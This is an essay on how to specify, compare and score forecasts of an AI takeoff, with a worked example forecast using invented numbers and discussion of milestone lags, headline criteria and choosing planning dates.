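Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives an example of why a forecast should name its judge. In 2016 two people bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell dishes made mainly from cultured meat for under $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly" meant or what counted as a restaurant, and they needed an arbiter. Metaculus allows only its own staff to resolve questions, except those it considers most important, for which it appoints a council. It normally rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. A question about takeoff would probably need a council and an exception to the 15-minute limit.

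The entry on conditions keeps readers from mistaking a hypothetical for a prediction. Pollett and colleagues distinguish forecasts of what will happen from projections of what would happen under stated assumptions. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 date for the superhuman AI researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which makes it partly a projection. Metaculus annuls a conditional question if the condition fails, so nobody is scored. This is fair, but a forecaster could avoid being proved wrong by choosing conditions that rarely hold. Asking for the probability of the condition as well prevents this.

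Giving the whole distribution prevents confusion between the most likely year, the median and the average. Newspapers confused the most likely year with the median when they reported that the *AI 2027* forecast had moved, though AI Futures Project concedes in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. The newspapers also attributed the forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's settings, so the form should also name the forecaster. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies a Metaculus question but displays the expected year (an average), whereas Metaculus gives the median. A small chance of a very late date makes the average later but barely changes the median.

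### One sentence, completed

"AI takeoff will probably come by 2029" leaves nearly every entry on the form blank. By some of the criteria already in use, the takeoff began in 2024. "By 2029" could mean before that year starts or before it ends, and "probably" could mean 51% or 95%. A complete version might read as follows, with numbers invented for illustration:

> This is version 1 of the forecast, issued on 7 December 2026. If there is no slowdown, meaning that no government or group of companies holds back the training of the most advanced models for more than six months, there is a 65% chance that an AI takeoff will begin by 31 December 2029. The chance is 20% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2032, and the other 20% covers later dates and no takeoff at all. The chance of a slowdown before 2030 is 30%, and in that case the chance of onset by the end of 2029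 is 20%. The takeoff begins at the end of the first twelve months in which the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by at least 30 points, about twice the yearly rise since April 2024, provided that it rises by at least 30 points again in the next twelve months. Publicly released models from any developer count. The index measures what AI can do on tests, whether or not people use it. The takeoff is complete at the end of the first four calendar years in which world output doubles, by the International Monetary Fund's first full estimate, and the chance of that by the end of 2040 is 15%. Scores count on the scale that Epoch AI used on 1 December 2026. Three named people who work for no AI company will convert the scores if the scale changes, choose a substitute if the index ends, and announce by 31 March 2031 whether the takeoff began by the end of 2029.

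Using the last two figures, a reader can calculate the unconditional chance, which is 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.20, or about 52%, so "probably" is only just true when the forecast includes slowdowns.

The table of other thresholds needs some view of how progress will change. Suppose that the forecaster starts from METR's figure of 1.4 times the old pace across all developers, and expects the excess over the old pace, now 0.4, to double every 18 months. To reach twice the old pace, the excess has to grow from 0.4 to 1, which takes 1.32 doublings, or about 24 months. The same calculation gives these central dates:

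| Criterion | Central date |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old pace, all developers | June 2027 |
| 2 times the old pace, all developers (headline) | December 2028 |
| 3 times the old pace, all developers | June 2030 |
| 2 times the old pace, Anthropic alone, starting from 1.9 | March 2027 |

Doubling the threshold from 1.5 to 3 delays the date by three years. Counting only the leading company instead of all companies brings the headline date forward by 21 months, from two years away to three months away. The forecast for when the leading company will accelerate is therefore three months.

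Few people will read all of this, and they don't need to if the short version is accurate. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks whether the headline overstates or understates the criteria. An accurate headline here would be "65% chance that AI test scores will be rising twice as fast by the end of 2029, if nobody slows development".

### Comparing forecasts that use different criteria

If two forecasts differ only in their thresholds on the same curve, the formulas for logistic and exponential growth are enough to convert one into the other. If the forecasts are for different milestones, the analyst can estimate the lag between the milestones as a probability distribution and add it to the earlier milestone's forecast date, so that both forecasts refer to the later one. This is usually better than converting to the earlier milestone, because subtracting an uncertain lag from an uncertain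 date can put the earlier event in the past even though it has not happened.

Suppose Anna forecasts a median wait of two years for the automated coder, and Ben forecasts a median wait of five years for superintelligence. Anna thinks the median lag from the automated coder to superintelligence is three years. Two plus three is five, so their forecasts seem to agree.

They do not, because the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians. Suppose both of Anna's waits are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that each logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. The wait for the coder then has about a two-thirds chance of being between 0.7 and 5.4 years, and the lag has the same chance of being between 1.1 and 8.2 years. A program can estimate the total by drawing both waits at random a million times, adding each pair and sorting the sums. If the two waits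 are independent, the median sum is about 6.1 years, and only about 40% of the sums are under five years. Anna therefore expects superintelligence about a year later than Ben.

The total has a later median because a step can run late by much more than it can finish early. A step expected to take two years can finish at most two years early but can easily finish three or four years late, so a quick second step seldom makes up for a slow first one.

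The gap shrinks if the waits depend on the same causes. Rapid progress in AI, for example, would probably shorten both. If the correlation between their logarithms is 0.5, the median total is about 5.6 years. If one wait completely determines the other, the median total is exactly five years, so analysts who add the medians are assuming complete dependence, usually without noticing.

Two Metaculus questions supply real figures for such a conversion. At the end of October 2025, the community's estimate for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) was 17 October 2027. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asked for the lag from weakly general AI to superintelligence. The median answer was 32.8 months, with a quarter of the probability below 9.5 months and a quarter above 135. Adding the medians gives July 2030 for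 superintelligence.

Those quartiles imply a standard deviation of about 2 for the logarithm of the lag, twice Anna's. If the wait for weakly general AI is independent of the lag and has a log standard deviation of 1, the combined median is about 6.4 years from October 2025. That puts superintelligence in the spring of 2032, almost two years later than the simple sum. The result is rough, because only 332 people had forecast the lag, while about 1,700 had forecast the first date, and the two groups may hold different views.

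Each forecaster should use their own estimate of the lag, since they may disagree about it. The analyst can then swap the lags to see where the forecasters disagree. If Anna's date for superintelligence matches Ben's once she uses his lag, they agree about when the automated coder will arrive and disagree only about how long superintelligence will take after that. The choice of lag can change a forecast by years. Lifland's own median for the lag from automated coder to superintelligence, for example, was about three years shorter than the median from his project's model.

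Converting a test score into a milestone adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expect test scores to rise fast can still expect AGI late, because they consider the tests a poor measure of progress towards it. It gives this as a major difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Two such forecasters could both predict the scores correctly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The analyst should therefore give a probability distribution for the score that the milestone requires, as well as for the date when AI reaches that score.

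No lag can convert "AGI 2027", because a lag needs a defined event at each end.

### Fixing a headline, and keeping it

A form with so many entries could make it easier to cheat. Suppose a forecaster publishes five criteria for takeoff, each with an independent 30% chance of being met by 2029. The chance that at least one is met is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so the forecaster can expect to claim success on at least one. Naming one headline criterion in advance and scoring only that one would prevent this. The other dates on the form would still inform the reader.

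A single criterion can be too narrow for an event as large as a takeoff. Tetlock explained in a class published by Edge (2015) that forecasting tournaments need questions small enough to settle rigorously, although people want answers to large ones. He proposed grouping small questions around a large one. Metaculus similarly suggests replacing "Will the US decline as a world power?" with questions about America's rank in world output, the dollar's share of reserves and the size of the public debt. A group of questions is a reasonable alternative to a single criterion, provided that the forecaster gives each question a probability beforehand and all of them count towards the score.

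Precise thresholds can instead become outdated as technology improves. In the 1990s, American export controls applied to "high-performance computers", starting at 195 million theoretical operations per second. LawAI reports that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and that the controls still became less effective. Companies can also target a threshold, for instance by training a model to do well on the tests in an index. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can miss the uncertainty its writer cared about.

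Vague criteria would only postpone the argument until people knew which answer suited them. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* discusses a compromise in which the writer states general principles and a procedure for deciding the details later. That seems sensible for events nobody can foresee, such as an index being discontinued, but the writer should still set the main threshold at the start. Forecasters also need to be able to revise a criterion that has stopped making sense. They should date every revision, and whoever scores them should judge the old forecast by its original criteria.

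A forecaster can improve their Brier score by switching criteria after the fact, even though the forecast was no more accurate. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 65% chance of takeoff by 2029 scores 0.42 if the headline criterion is not met, but 0.12 if they quietly switch to an easier criterion that has been met.

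Metaculus discourages changing a question once it is open, because a change can alter the meaning of forecasts that people have already made. It typically records any change in the question itself. It resolves a question as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them. Neither outcome is scored, and both are better than deciding afterwards what the forecaster must have meant.

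A strict reading of the rules can go too far. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* includes a discussion in which one participant used a market on the exchange Kalshi, where many traders lost real money, to illustrate how hard it is to write exact rules that also match the headline question. The same participant saw some merit in setting technicalities aside. For a takeoff forecast, the panel could publish its opinion that the rules failed to capture what the forecast meant, and the forecaster could issue a better version. The old score should stand unless the rules themselves call for annulment.

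Lifland and colleagues' update shows why the old version should stay on record. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the chance at 50% that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. If it arrives in 2028, the August forecast will look better than the November one, but readers couldn't see this on a website that showed only the latest date.

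Old forecasts also help readers judge whose new ones to trust. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts, including his own from March 2025, against the previous 18 months of progress. His own had been too low. Superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He could make this comparison only where people had predicted something measurable.

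### Which single date to use

Planners who can't act on a distribution can use a single date, but the right date depends on the decision. A company's security team should care about capability at the leading developer, while a labour ministry should care more about how many firms use AI, which may lag capability by years.

The costs of being early or late determine which point of the distribution to use. Suppose that being ready a year too early costs E and being a year late costs L, and let F be the chance that the takeoff has begun by the planned date. Postponing the plan slightly saves money at rate E if the takeoff has not yet begun, and adds cost at rate L if it has. The best date is where these balance:

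E(1 − F) = L × F, so F = E / (E + L)

If being late is as bad as being early, F is 50% and the planner should use the median date. If being late is nine times as bad, F is 10% and the planner should be ready by the date by which there is a 10% chance that the takeoff has begun.

A commenter on *Broad timelines* argues that most people should concentrate on early dates because fewer people are working on the problem now, early takeoffs are riskier, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little. This is a good argument for safety researchers, whose work may matter most if the takeoff is soon, but it gives a pension fund no reason to ignore later dates such as 2045. thezvi, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, rejects plans that need time beyond 2027, and also plans that fail if the main events come later and have no fallback.

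Using the invented figures in the completed forecast, and assuming no slowdown, a security team should be ready during 2027 if each year of being late does nine times as much harm as each year of being early. An office for which being early is as harmful as being late could wait until the end of 2028.
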